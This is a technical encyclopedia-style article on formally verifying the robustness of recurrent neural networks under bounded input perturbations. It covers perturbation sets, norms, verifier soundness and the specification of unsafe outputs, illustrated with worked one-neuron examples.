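# Formal robustness verification of recurrent neural networks under bounded input perturbations

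## Recurrent networks and what it means to verify one

Formal robustness verification attempts to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot push its output into a region that its users regard as unsafe. A recurrent network's input is a sequence, such as a speech recording or a run of sensor readings, and noise or an adversary may slightly alter every element. The network cannot be run on all of the infinitely many altered sequences, so a proof has to cover them together.

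A neural network consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In a feed-forward network the numbers pass through the layers once and leave nothing behind for the next input. A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and carries it forward from one time step to the next. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, write the basic version as two equations:

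h_t = f(W_hh h_{t−1} + W_hx x_t + b_h)

o_t = g(W_oh h_t + b_o)

At step t, x_t is the input, h_t the hidden state and o_t the output. The matrices W_hh, W_hx and W_oh contain the weights, and the vectors b_h and b_o contain the biases. Training fixes all of them before verification begins, and every step uses the same weights and biases. The activation functions are f and g. The hidden state usually starts as the zero vector, and the evaluation runs for T steps, where T is the horizon. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, treats the network as an automaton with infinitely many states, whose transition function maps the current hidden state and the next input to the next hidden state.

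The common activation functions act on each coordinate z separately:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero;
- sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), whose values lie between 0 and 1;
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)), whose values lie between −1 and 1.

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so linear constraints can describe it exactly once the sign of its input z is known. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so linear constraints can only bound them from above and below.

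Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a recurrent network with a single hidden neuron that is small enough to work by hand. All its weights are 1 and its biases 0, and the output is simply the hidden state:

h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t), o_t = h_t

On the input sequence (0.5, 1.5, −1, −3) it produces the outputs 0.5, 2, 1, 0.

| Step t | Input x_t | Previous state h_{t−1} | Sum before ReLU | Output o_t |
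|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The third output is 1 although the third input is negative, because the state still contains what the first two inputs added.

Many applications use a more elaborate design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) or the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both address the vanishing gradient problem, in which the training signal for early steps fades as it passes back through many later ones. An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state, which *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026) describes as a longer memory beside the hidden state. Gates control what enters the cell state, what stays in it and what leaves it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, so 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets it through. The GRU works similarly but has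 fewer gates and no separate cell state. The multiplication complicates verification because the gates depend on the hidden state. When the input is uncertain, both the gate and the signal it multiplies are uncertain.

Recurrent networks are still widely used. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) names the recurrent neural network transducer as a dominant design for production systems that transcribe speech as it arrives. One of the transducer's three components is a recurrent network that runs over the labels already produced. LSTMs are a standard choice for forecasting fluid flows and other dynamical systems. *Deep Learning-based Techniques for Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025) lists their use in estimating the state of wireless channels. Recurrence has also returned in a newer form in state-space models such as Mamba, which process text of any length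 with a fixed-size state.

### Attacks, tests and proofs

An adversarial input is one that has been deliberately altered, usually only slightly, to make a network fail. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built such inputs for an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They computed how strongly the output depended on each word's numerical encoding, then swapped words for others whose encodings lay in the damaging direction. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, though its accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78 percent before the attack. Numerical sequences can be altered more finely than text. The usual starting point is the fast gradient sign method, which computes the derivative of the network's error with respect to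 each input and moves every input by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the error. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that Mode and Hoque successfully used this method and an iterated version of it against LSTM and GRU forecasters.

An attack can prove that a network is not robust by finding a failure, but an attack that finds none does not prove robustness. In the one-neuron network, suppose each of the four inputs may change by up to 0.6, and the question is whether the fourth output, which is 0 on the original sequence, can become positive. At step 4 the sum before ReLU is −2. Tiny changes to the inputs leave this sum negative and the output at 0, so every derivative is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the inputs unchanged. However, the sequence (1.1, 2.1, −0.4, −2.4) is within the limit and produces the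 outputs 1.1, 3.2, 2.8 and 0.4.

Random testing does only a little better here. About one in 1,900 sequences within the limit gives a positive fourth output, so a test of a thousand random sequences will miss them all roughly 60 percent of the time.

If the limit is reduced to 0.4, a single evaluation is enough to prove that the fourth output is 0 for all of the infinitely many permitted sequences. The network only adds numbers and cuts them off at zero, so raising an input can never lower an output. The fourth output is therefore largest when every input is raised by the full 0.4, and that sequence gives outputs of 0.9, 2.8, 2.2 and 0. Realistic networks have negative weights as well as positive ones and don't allow this shortcut, so verifying them takes more complex methods.

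A network can still have failures that strong attacks do not find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 feed-forward networks to behave robustly almost everywhere but fail at inputs chosen in advance. They then attacked the networks with repeated gradient steps, 5,000 per run from 1,000 random starting points, and with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attack methods. They kept only the 206 planted failures that none of these attacks found. Because the failures were planted, the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training produces similar ones. Nothing about recurrence would make it safer to treat a failed attack as a guarantee of robustness.

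Tests under realistic noise serve another purpose, which is to help engineers choose between designs. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026) measured classifiers for automated driving systems under simulated signal corruption. In one test, the GRU's macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all classes equally, fell from 0.856 at the lowest noise level to 0.805 at the highest. This score is an average over the noise that happened to occur, and it already allows for individual failures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a single counterexample inside the stated limit refutes a certificate, but one more failure cannot falsify a reported robustness score.

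### Verifiers and their verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input sequence, a limit on changes to that sequence and a description of the unsafe outputs, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". A counterexample is an altered sequence, within the limit, on which the network produces an unsafe output. In the example above, (1.1, 2.1, −0.4, −2.4) is a counterexample to the claim that the fourth output stays at 0 under changes of up to 0.6.

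A verifier is sound if it returns "robust" only when the network is robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a robust network. Definitions of completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that an attack program that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete by this definition. Such a program is not sound, so its "robust" verdict does not guarantee that the network is robust.

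An outsider can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but no single run can confirm a "robust" verdict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes contest rules that rest on this difference. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that returned "violated", and the organisers run its counterexample through a reference implementation of the network to see whether the output breaks the specification. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150, which discourages guessing.

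Most verifiers use a few mathematical tools. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear constraints. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers, which lets it record whether each ReLU's input is above or below zero. The reachable set at a step is the set of all hidden states, or all outputs, that permitted input sequences can produce there. If a verifier can compute a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable outputs, and that set contains no unsafe output, the network is robust. *FAME* (2026) classes mixed-integer solvers as complete and methods based on enclosing bounds as incomplete, because a method that uses loose bounds can fail to prove a true property.

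### Why recurrence makes the task harder

Raising only the first input of the one-neuron network by 0.1 gives outputs of 0.6, 2.1, 1.1 and 0. The change reaches the second and third steps at full size and disappears at the fourth, where ReLU replaces the negative sum with 0. If the recurrent weight were w instead of 1, a change δ at step 1 would reach step t as w^(t−1) δ, as long as the neuron stayed above zero. By step 50, a weight of 1.1 would multiply the change by about 107, and a weight of 0.9 would shrink it to less than 0.6 percent of its original size. A feed-forward network also passes changes from layer to layer, but its depth is fixed and each layer normally has its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, for as long as the sequence lasts.

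In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) describe how the slack a verifier introduces in its bounds at one neuron also feeds back through the recurrent connections and builds up, until the verifier cannot certify sequences at which the network is robust. Slack at an early step does more harm than slack at a late one because it passes through more recurrent steps before reaching the output.

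The slack can grow even while the true uncertainty stays small. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, distinguish the precision a verifier loses within one step from the loss that compounds across steps, and they illustrate the second with a linear recurrence of two neurons. Each step rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees, shortens it to about 85 percent of its length, and adds an input between −ε and ε. The shortening keeps the true state within about 4.7ε of zero. However, a verifier that stores one interval per neuron encloses the state in an upright box. The rotation tilts this box, so the upright box that encloses the result has to be bigger. The half-width after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is 13ε after 10 steps, 93ε after 20, and grows without bound, even though each box is the smallest that fits around the image of the previous one.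 Disks avoid the problem in this example, so the choice of shape matters more for a recurrent network than its effect on a single step would suggest.

Exact verification is already NP-complete for feed-forward ReLU networks with linear constraints, and Jacoby and colleagues note that computation time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Copying a recurrent network once per time step turns it into a feed-forward one, but multiplies its size by the number of time steps T, which can reach the hundreds in real applications.

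If the horizon is not fixed, no algorithm can solve the verification problem in general. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden neurons and a sigmoid output, whether some input string of any length receives a score of at least one half. The proof constructs a recurrent network that imitates a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states with set probabilities. The corresponding question for these automata was already known to be undecidable. With ReLU activations and a fixed horizon T, the problem is decidable, and the remaining difficulty is the running time.

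## The perturbations allowed at each step of the sequence

Before a verifier can run, its user has to say exactly which altered sequences the proof must cover. Tran and colleagues give the usual definition, which they call an ε-bounded attack. It surrounds each input x_t with a perturbation set:

X_t = {x′ : x_t − ε ≤ x′ ≤ x_t + ε}

If x_t is a vector, the inequalities apply to each coordinate separately, so X_t is a box. An altered sequence can take any element of X_t as its input at step t, regardless of its inputs at other steps, so the permitted sequences form the product X_1 × X_2 × … × X_T. For a network that reads 40 numbers per step over 20 steps, this product is an 800-dimensional box. Although altered sequences are conventionally called attacks, the same set can also describe unintentional sensor noise.

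The sets need not surround a recorded sequence. Jacoby and colleagues introduce their method with a query in which every input of the one-neuron network may lie anywhere between −3 and 3. Robustness questions do start from a given sequence, however, and for the sequence (0.5, 1.5, −1, −3) with ε = 0.25 the same network gives these intervals:

| Step t | Input x_t | Perturbation set X_t | Sum before ReLU | Possible outputs |
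|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | [0.25, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.75] |
| 2 | 1.5 | [1.25, 1.75] | [1.5, 2.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
| 3 | −1 | [−1.25, −0.75] | [0.25, 1.75] | [0.25, 1.75] |
| 4 | −3 | [−3.25, −2.75] | [−3, −1] | {0} |

Since this network's outputs never fall when an input rises, lowering every input by 0.25 gives the lower end of each output interval, and raising every input by 0.25 gives the upper end. The values in between occur too, because the output changes continuously with the inputs. The first three intervals are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 wide, because each step adds uncertainty to that already in the hidden state. At step 4 the sum before ReLU is negative for every permitted sequence, so the output is 0.

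### One limit per step or one for the whole sequence

"Robust up to 0.25" is ambiguous when the input is a sequence, because the limit may apply to the change at each step, as in the ε-bounded attack, or to the total change across all steps. How much this matters depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The ε-bounded attack limits the ℓ∞ norm.

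Write δ_t = x′_t − x_t for the change at step t, and suppose that each δ_t has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. The ℓ2 norm of the whole change is then

√(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ √(Tε²) = ε√T

and it equals ε√T when every step uses its full allowance. Over 100 steps, the sequence as a whole may move ten times as far as any single input. Under the ℓ∞ norm the two readings coincide, because the largest coordinate of the whole change is at most ε exactly when the largest coordinate at each step is. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, a method for computing robustness bounds of recurrent networks, give the general rule: per-step ℓ_p balls of radius ε allow a total change of T^(1/p) ε.

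In the running example, a limit of 0.25 on the change at each step lets the third output range over [0.25, 1.75]. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.25 on the change to the whole sequence instead, the three changes can add up to at most 0.25√3, or about 0.43, so the third output stays within [0.57, 1.43]. An ℓ1 limit of 0.25 on the whole sequence keeps it within [0.75, 1.25].

A proof for per-step ℓ2 balls of radius ε also covers every perturbation whose total ℓ2 norm is at most ε, since no single step can then exceed ε. A proof for perturbations of bounded total ℓ2 norm covers the per-step balls over a sequence of T steps only if that bound is at least ε√T.

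Confusing the two readings can distort comparisons between sequence lengths. Ko and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into 4 or 14 slices and trained recurrent networks to classify each image from its slices, fed in order. For each image they computed a certified radius, the largest per-step ε at which their method could prove that the classification stays the same. The averages below are for networks with 64 hidden neurons, and the total radii are calculated from the T^(1/p) rule.

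| Norm | Per step, T = 4 | Per step, T = 14 | Ratio | Total, T = 4 | Total, T = 14 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0219 | 0.0087 | 2.5 | 0.0219 | 0.0087 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2487 | 0.0526 | 4.7 | 0.497 | 0.197 | 2.5 |
| ℓ1 | 1.3199 | 0.1578 | 8.4 | 5.28 | 2.21 | 2.4 |

The total radii shrink by nearly the same factor in all three norms for the longer network. The radius per step shrinks far more under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞, mostly because the same image is divided into more steps.

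In *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022) avoid the ambiguity by defining the size of a sequence as the largest norm of any of its elements. Bounding the size of a perturbation sequence by ε therefore limits the perturbation at every step to ε, whichever norm is used within a step.

### What independence between steps buys

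The hidden state h_{t−1} depends only on the inputs up to step t−1. If x_t can be chosen independently of those inputs, every reachable h_{t−1} can occur with every element of X_t. A verifier can therefore compute the reachable states at step t from X_t and the reachable states at step t−1, without tracking which inputs led to each state. If the whole sequence shared a single perturbation budget, the verifier would also have to track how much of that budget had been used to reach each state.

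Independence also simplifies optimisation. Many verifiers bound an output by a linear expression a_1·x′_1 + … + a_T·x′_T plus a constant. Over a product set, the maximum of a sum is the sum of the separate maxima:

max Σ_t a_t·x′_t = Σ_t (a_t·x_t + ε‖a_t‖_q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For an ℓ∞ limit, ‖a_t‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients at step t. Each step contributes one term, so there is no need to search over combinations of steps. The bounds of Ko and colleagues and of Lin and Hong both end in a sum of this form.

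Real errors are often dependent. A badly calibrated sensor may add the same offset to every reading, and a slow drift makes neighbouring errors similar. Such dependence can change the range of possible outputs. If the recurrent weight of the one-neuron network is −1 instead of 1, then h_t = ReLU(x_t − h_{t−1}), and the inputs (1, 3, 5, 7) produce 1, 2, 3, 4. As long as the sums stay positive, the fourth output is x_4 − x_3 + x_2 − x_1. A constant offset cancels, so the output stays at exactly 4, whereas independent changes of up to 0.25 in each input can move it anywhere from 3 to 5.

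The ε-box contains the sequences with a constant offset, so a "robust" verdict for the box also covers them, but a "not robust" verdict may depend on errors that alternate in sign from step to step, which a miscalibrated sensor would not produce. A more accurate model of each altered input would be x_t + b + n_t, where b is one offset for the whole sequence and n_t is a smaller independent error at each step. These constraints are still linear, but b connects all the steps, so the verifier can no longer treat each step's input independently. Lin and Hong name temporally correlated noise among the perturbation models that could change their results.

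### Perturbing only part of a sequence

Some analyses let only one step change. Using this approach on handwriting recorded as a series of pen movements, Ko and colleagues found that later points usually had larger certified radii than earlier ones. They reasoned that an early point affects the position of everything after it, so a late point can move further without changing the digit. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, saw the same pattern on digit images cut into seven slices, but attributed it to the verifier, whose bounds loosen over more steps when the change comes early. Since both effects may be present, a small certified radius at an early step is weak evidence that the network itself is sensitive there.

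Proofs that each cover a change to one step do not combine into a proof that covers changes to the whole sequence. In the original running example, suppose the third output must stay below 1.5. Changing any one input by 0.25 raises it to at most 1.25, but changing the first three inputs by 0.25 each can raise it to 1.75. Ryou and colleagues used single-slice changes to match the earlier experiments, but considered it more natural to assume that an adversary can alter the entire input.

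For industrial sensor data, perturbations can also be restricted by feature. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, studied networks that estimate a battery's charge and a turbine engine's remaining life. They tested four combinations, perturbing either one feature or all features, at either one time step or all of them. If an engineer knows that only one sensor is unreliable, perturbing only its feature gives a smaller set of possible inputs, so a proof is more likely to succeed. The result then depends on the other sensors being accurate.

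### Sound, images, words and symbols

Speech classifiers usually read a processed version of the recording. The processing cuts the signal into short frames and computes the energy of each frame in several frequency bands. Ryou and colleagues place the ε-limit on the raw signal, before this processing, and state it in decibels relative to the loudest sample:

dB(s) = max_i 20 log₁₀|s_i|, size of the change δ = dB(δ) − dB(s)

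At −20 dB, each sample may change by up to a tenth of the recording's peak amplitude. In the spoken-digit test, each frame contained 256 samples and a new frame began every 200 samples, so neighbouring frames shared 56 samples. One altered sample can therefore change two of the network's inputs. Although the raw samples vary independently, the frames do not, so a separate box around each processed frame would include combinations that no altered recording could produce. Defining the perturbation on the raw signal avoids this mismatch, but requires bounding the processing as well.

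Camera images raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues model a robot whose camera may shift or rotate and whose images may be blurred or cloudy. They write the altered input as Φ(τ(O(t)) + ξ(t)), where O(t) is the original image, τ a geometric deformation, ξ(t) bounded noise and Φ the preprocessing. A slight rotation can move a sharp edge across a pixel and change that pixel from black to white. A box that bounds each pixel separately and is wide enough to include the rotation would also include many images that no such rotation could produce.

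Text has no natural notion of adding 0.01 to a word. Networks represent words as vectors, called embeddings, and a verifier can enclose the vectors of permitted substitutes. Xie and Alanwar take each word and up to eight close neighbours, from a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together, and draw the smallest box around them. The box at each position is independent of the others, so the product covers every combination of substitutions. With nine choices per word, a 71-word review has more than 10^67 versions. (Xie and Alanwar also use such boxes for perturbed contexts of unlimited length.)

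Most points in these boxes don't correspond to any word, so a failure at such a point doesn't give a sentence that misleads the network. Xie and Alanwar can also shrink the boxes towards the original words by a factor ε between 0 and 1. The boxes are certain to contain all the substitutes only when ε = 1. A proof at ε = 0.5 may leave out some or all of the substitutes, so it doesn't show that half of them are safe.

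Comparing strings of symbols step by step can be misleading. Inserting a 0 at the front of 101010 gives 0101010, which differs from the original at every position they share. The edit distance between them, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, is 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, use this distance and add an oracle, a finite automaton that supplies the correct label of every string. Their perturbation set contains only strings that are no farther from the original than the nearest string with a different correct label, and they count a failure only if the altered string has the same correct label as the original.

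The oracle matters because the rule being learned determines how often a single edit changes the correct label. Wang and colleagues tested networks on simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s. One rule accepts a string if it contains even numbers of both 0s and 1s. Any single edit to an accepted string breaks this rule, so a network should change its answer, and the set of harmless perturbations contains only the original string. Under the rule that accepts only strings of 1s, the average distance between strings with different labels grows with length, from 2.51 edits at 8 symbols to 4 at 14.

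The networks of Pal and colleagues accept time series of any length, so the horizon T can vary from one input to the next. Their noise model, like the ε-bounded attack, leaves the number of steps in a series unchanged, so it does not cover missing readings or delays. If the running example's inputs arrive one step late, preceded by a 0, the sequence becomes (0, 0.5, 1.5, −1). Its third input differs from the original third input by 2.5, ten times the limit used above, although the signal is the same.

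### Where the box fits badly

A single ε sets the same limit for every feature. A motion sensor of the kind Ryou and colleagues tested records both accelerations and angular velocities, and a change of 0.01 in one is not comparable with a change of 0.01 in the other. The simplest remedy is a separate limit ε_i for each feature i. Engineers often get the same effect by dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training. An ε of 0.01 then means 0.01 standard deviations, so a temperature with a standard deviation of 5 degrees can change by up to 0.05 degrees.

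Pal and colleagues instead size the noise as a percentage of the actual value. The noise then adapts to large and small features, but its size depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. One percent of 20 degrees Celsius is 0.2 degrees, while one percent of the same temperature in kelvin is about 2.9 degrees. A reading of zero gets no noise. Percentages suit instruments whose error grows with the reading, and a fixed ε_i is more suitable when the error is constant.

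Even with well-chosen scales, the box may also contain sequences that no sensor could produce. In the example with a recurrent weight of −1, the fourth output reaches 5 only on (0.75, 3.25, 4.75, 7.25), where the readings rise by 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose the measured quantity cannot rise by more than 2.1 between readings. The fourth output is the sum of the rise from x_1 to x_2 and the rise from x_3 to x_4, so its true maximum is 4.2. A verifier given only the box would report a violation of the limit "below 4.5", with a physically impossible counterexample. Adding the rate limit as a linear constraint removes this false alarm but makes the values allowed at each step depend on those at neighbouring steps.

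A harder problem arises when the correct answer changes inside the box. Suppose a network should raise an alarm if a tank has received more than 2 litres in total, and the recorded inflows are 0.9 and 1.0 litres. With ε = 0.25 at each step, the total may lie anywhere between 1.4 and 2.4 litres. A network that is correct on every sequence in the box must raise the alarm for some and not for others, so a verifier that checks for a constant verdict will report it as not robust, while a network that never raises the alarm would pass. A constant verdict is the right requirement if the altered readings are errors and the true inflow is still 1.9 litres, but not if they are other possible inflows. The box is the same in both cases, so the user has to decide which interpretation applies before attempting a proof.

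### What a chosen ε can justify

Jacoby and colleagues state that they chose the 0.01 limit in their speaker-recognition benchmark arbitrarily. The inputs are 25 random points, each repeated unchanged at every time step. Tran and colleagues reused the same points and limit to compare their tool with the earlier one. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, since every tool is tested on the same problems. But the results are weak evidence about whether an attacker could fool a speaker-recognition system, because the inputs are not speech and the limit is not based on microphone noise or on what a listener would notice.

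Decibel limits have a physical meaning but can be too small to matter. Digital audio often stores amplitudes as 16-bit integers, whose smallest step is 1/32,768 of the largest amplitude, or about −90 dB. Ryou and colleagues tested perturbations between −90 and −70 dB on spoken digits and down to −110 dB on spoken commands. At −70 dB, each sample of a full-volume recording may change by about ten steps. At −110 dB, it may change by only a tenth of a step, so the perturbation set contains no other 16-bit recording. A proof at that level shows that the verifier can handle a realistic network, but gives almost no protection against altered audio files.

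A manufacturer's guaranteed maximum error is a better basis for ε, because the box then contains every error the device should make. Random noise often has no maximum. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent across the 800 numbers of a 20-step sequence with 40 features. Setting ε = 3σ covers 99.7 percent of individual errors, but only about 12 percent of noise sequences lie entirely inside the box. At 4σ, 95 percent do. Under this noise model, a proof at 4σ guarantees safe outputs with a probability of at least 95 percent. A longer sequence would need a larger ε for the same guarantee.

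Researchers can also search for the largest ε at which they can prove robustness. Ko and colleagues use a binary search, and Lin and Hong raise a per-step ℓ2 limit from 0.005 to 0.1 in increments of 0.001. The perturbation sets are nested, so a proof at one ε covers all smaller values. Users can then compare the result with the errors they expect, but the comparison may be inconclusive. For the four-step network with 64 hidden neurons, Ko and colleagues proved robustness up to an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0219, and their attack needed an average of 0.2957 to cause an error. If a sensor's error can reach 0.1, users can't tell from these results whether the network is safe to use with it.

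## Unsafe output regions and the yes-or-no question

The perturbation sets determine which sequences a proof must cover. The user also has to say which outputs count as failures. Tran and colleagues do this with one unsafe region per step, the set of outputs o_t that satisfy

C_t o_t ≤ d_t

Each row of the matrix C_t and the matching entry of the vector d_t define one linear inequality. An output is unsafe if it satisfies all of them. The unsafe region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) if there is one inequality, and a polyhedron (a region with flat sides) if there are several. If a step has no requirement, its unsafe region is empty.

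Given a network, a sequence x_1, …, x_T, a limit ε and these regions, the verifier has to decide whether the following statement is true:

for every (x′_1, …, x′_T) in X_1 × … × X_T and every t from 1 to T, the output o′_t does not satisfy C_t o′_t ≤ d_t.

If the statement is true, the network is robust at the sequence x_1, …, x_T. The statement covers all permitted alterations of that sequence, but it does not establish robustness at any other sequence.

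In the running example, the one-neuron network reads (0.5, 1.5, −1, −3) with ε = 0.25, and its second output can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. Suppose the user declares o_2 ≥ 2.6 unsafe, which in standard form is −o_2 ≤ −2.6. No permitted input sequence produces an output in this region, so the network is robust. If the threshold is 2.4 instead, the inputs (0.75, 1.75) produce a second output of 2.5, and the network is not robust. The third and fourth inputs don't affect the second output because they arrive after it.

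### "And" within a step, "or" between steps

Most verifiers look for a violation and report robustness if they can prove that none exists. A violation is a permitted sequence for which C_t o′_t ≤ d_t at one or more steps t. This condition is a disjunction over steps, satisfied if the output is unsafe at step 1, or at step 2, and so on up to T.

For Tran and colleagues, a violation needs to enter only one of the unsafe regions. Their algorithm checks the regions one at a time and stops at the first one that the outputs can reach. However, they list the regions as a conjunction, P_1 ∧ P_2 ∧ … ∧ P_T, which could be read as requiring a violation to enter all of them. Jacoby and colleagues write the condition explicitly as a disjunction. In their query with inputs between −3 and 3, a violation is an output of at least 16 at any of five steps. No violation exists, because each step adds at most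 3, so the output cannot exceed 15.

Confusing the two readings can produce a false proof. Suppose the unsafe regions in the running example are o_1 ≥ 0.8 and o_2 ≥ 2.4. The first output never exceeds 0.75, so no sequence enters both regions. A search for a sequence that enters both would find nothing, and the user might conclude that the network is robust, even though the sequence (0.75, 1.75) enters the second region.

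This mistake is easy to make in VNN-LIB, the standard language for describing such problems to a verifier. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a precise meaning. A query consists of assertions, and it is satisfiable if some input makes all of them true. If two violations are in separate assertions, the query is therefore satisfiable only if one input causes both. To cover inputs that cause either one, the user must join the violations with "or" inside a single assertion. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB accepts only queries about whether an input with certain properties exists, so users have to negate a requirement of the form "for every input" by hand. For a robustness query, "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no input violates the requirement.

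### When the label must not change

A classifier computes one score per label and chooses the label with the highest score. Let l be its label for the original sequence. A rival label j overtakes l or draws level with it when

o_j − o_l ≥ 0

This is a half-space. In standard form it is o_l − o_j ≤ 0, so the single row of C_t has 1 in position l, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. With K labels there are K − 1 such half-spaces, one for each rival label j. The unsafe set is their union, because the label is at risk if the output enters any of them.

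Putting all K − 1 inequalities into one matrix C_t would describe their intersection, where every rival scores at least as high as l. This would miss some unsafe outputs. With l = 1 and scores (2, 2.5, 1), label 2 scores higher than label 1 but label 3 scores lower, so the intersection does not contain this unsafe output. A verifier that accepts only one polyhedron per step therefore has to run a separate check for each rival, which means 19 checks for a network that distinguishes 20 speakers.

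The one-neuron network becomes a classifier if its output layer computes three scores from the hidden state:

A = 3, B = 2.8, C = 4h_t − 6

At step 2 of the original sequence, the hidden state is 2 and the scores are 3 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, so the label is A and the runner-up is B. When the inputs change to (0.75, 1.75), the hidden state rises to 2.5 and C's score rises to 4, so the label becomes C.

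### Which rivals and which steps

A verifier that checked only the runner-up would miss this failure, because B's score can never reach A's. The ranking on the original sequence does not show how quickly each score changes with the inputs. Checking only the runner-up saves K − 2 checks, and any failure it finds is real, but a "robust" verdict does not cover the other rivals.

Published experiments use both versions. For the speaker-recognition networks, Jacoby and colleagues check whether the label with the second-highest score can reach the top label's score at the final step. Tran and colleagues require the label at the final step to stay the same, which involves all 19 rivals. The two tools' verdicts on these networks therefore answer slightly different questions.

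Both groups test only the final step. The next table compares this with requiring the label to be A at every step, again with ε = 0.25.

| Horizon T | Possible h_T | Possible scores of C | Runner-up only, step T | All rivals, step T | All rivals, steps 1 to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.25, 0.75] | [−5, −3] | robust | robust | robust |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.5] | [0, 4] | robust | not robust | not robust |
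| 3 | [0.25, 1.75] | [−5, 1] | robust | robust | not robust |
| 4 | {0} | {−6} | robust | robust | not robust |

Once the label can change at some step, the every-step requirement fails for all longer horizons, but the final-step requirement can fail at one horizon and hold at the next. The better choice depends on when someone acts on the output. The final-step requirement is enough for a network that identifies a speaker once the recording ends, but an alarm that can sound at any time needs the every-step requirement.

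Final-step verdicts are even harder to apply to other horizons when the reference label also changes. Jacoby and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both determine the label separately for each horizon, so a proof of robustness for T steps does not show whether the network is robust for T + 1. Tran and colleagues' exact method found a small network robust at one test input for 5, 15 and 20 steps, but not for 10. At another input, the network was robust for 5 and 15 steps, but not for 10 or 20. Loose bounds cannot explain these reversals because the method is exact.

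Some decisions depend on several steps but not all of them. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that judge whether a cloud of moving dots drifts left or right, a task from research on human and animal decision-making. The network chooses 1 if its last r outputs are all at least 0.5, and −1 if they are all at most −0.5. Otherwise it makes no decision. To prove that the network chooses 1, a verifier must rule out an output below 0.5 at each of the last r steps, which fits the per-step format. Proving only that the network never chooses −1 does not fit that format, because a violation requires all r outputs to be at most −0.5 in the same run.

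### Ties, tolerances and margins

If ε is 0.125, the largest possible hidden state at step 2 is 2.25, which gives C a score of exactly 3, equal to A's. The condition "C ≥ A" is then satisfiable, but "C > A" is not. Whether the tie changes the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Bollig defines the top-scoring labels as a set, from which the classifier outputs the one with the lowest number. Under this rule, a tie changes the label only if the rival has a lower number than the original label.

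The non-strict form counts every tie as a failure, so a "robust" verdict holds under any tie-breaking rule. It also occasionally produces a counterexample on which the label does not change. Jacoby and colleagues describe a violation as a higher score for the runner-up, but their query uses ≥, so a tie would also satisfy it. Exact ties are rare when scores vary continuously. They are more common if the output layer applies ReLU, which sets negative weighted sums to 0, so all labels tie when every sum is negative.

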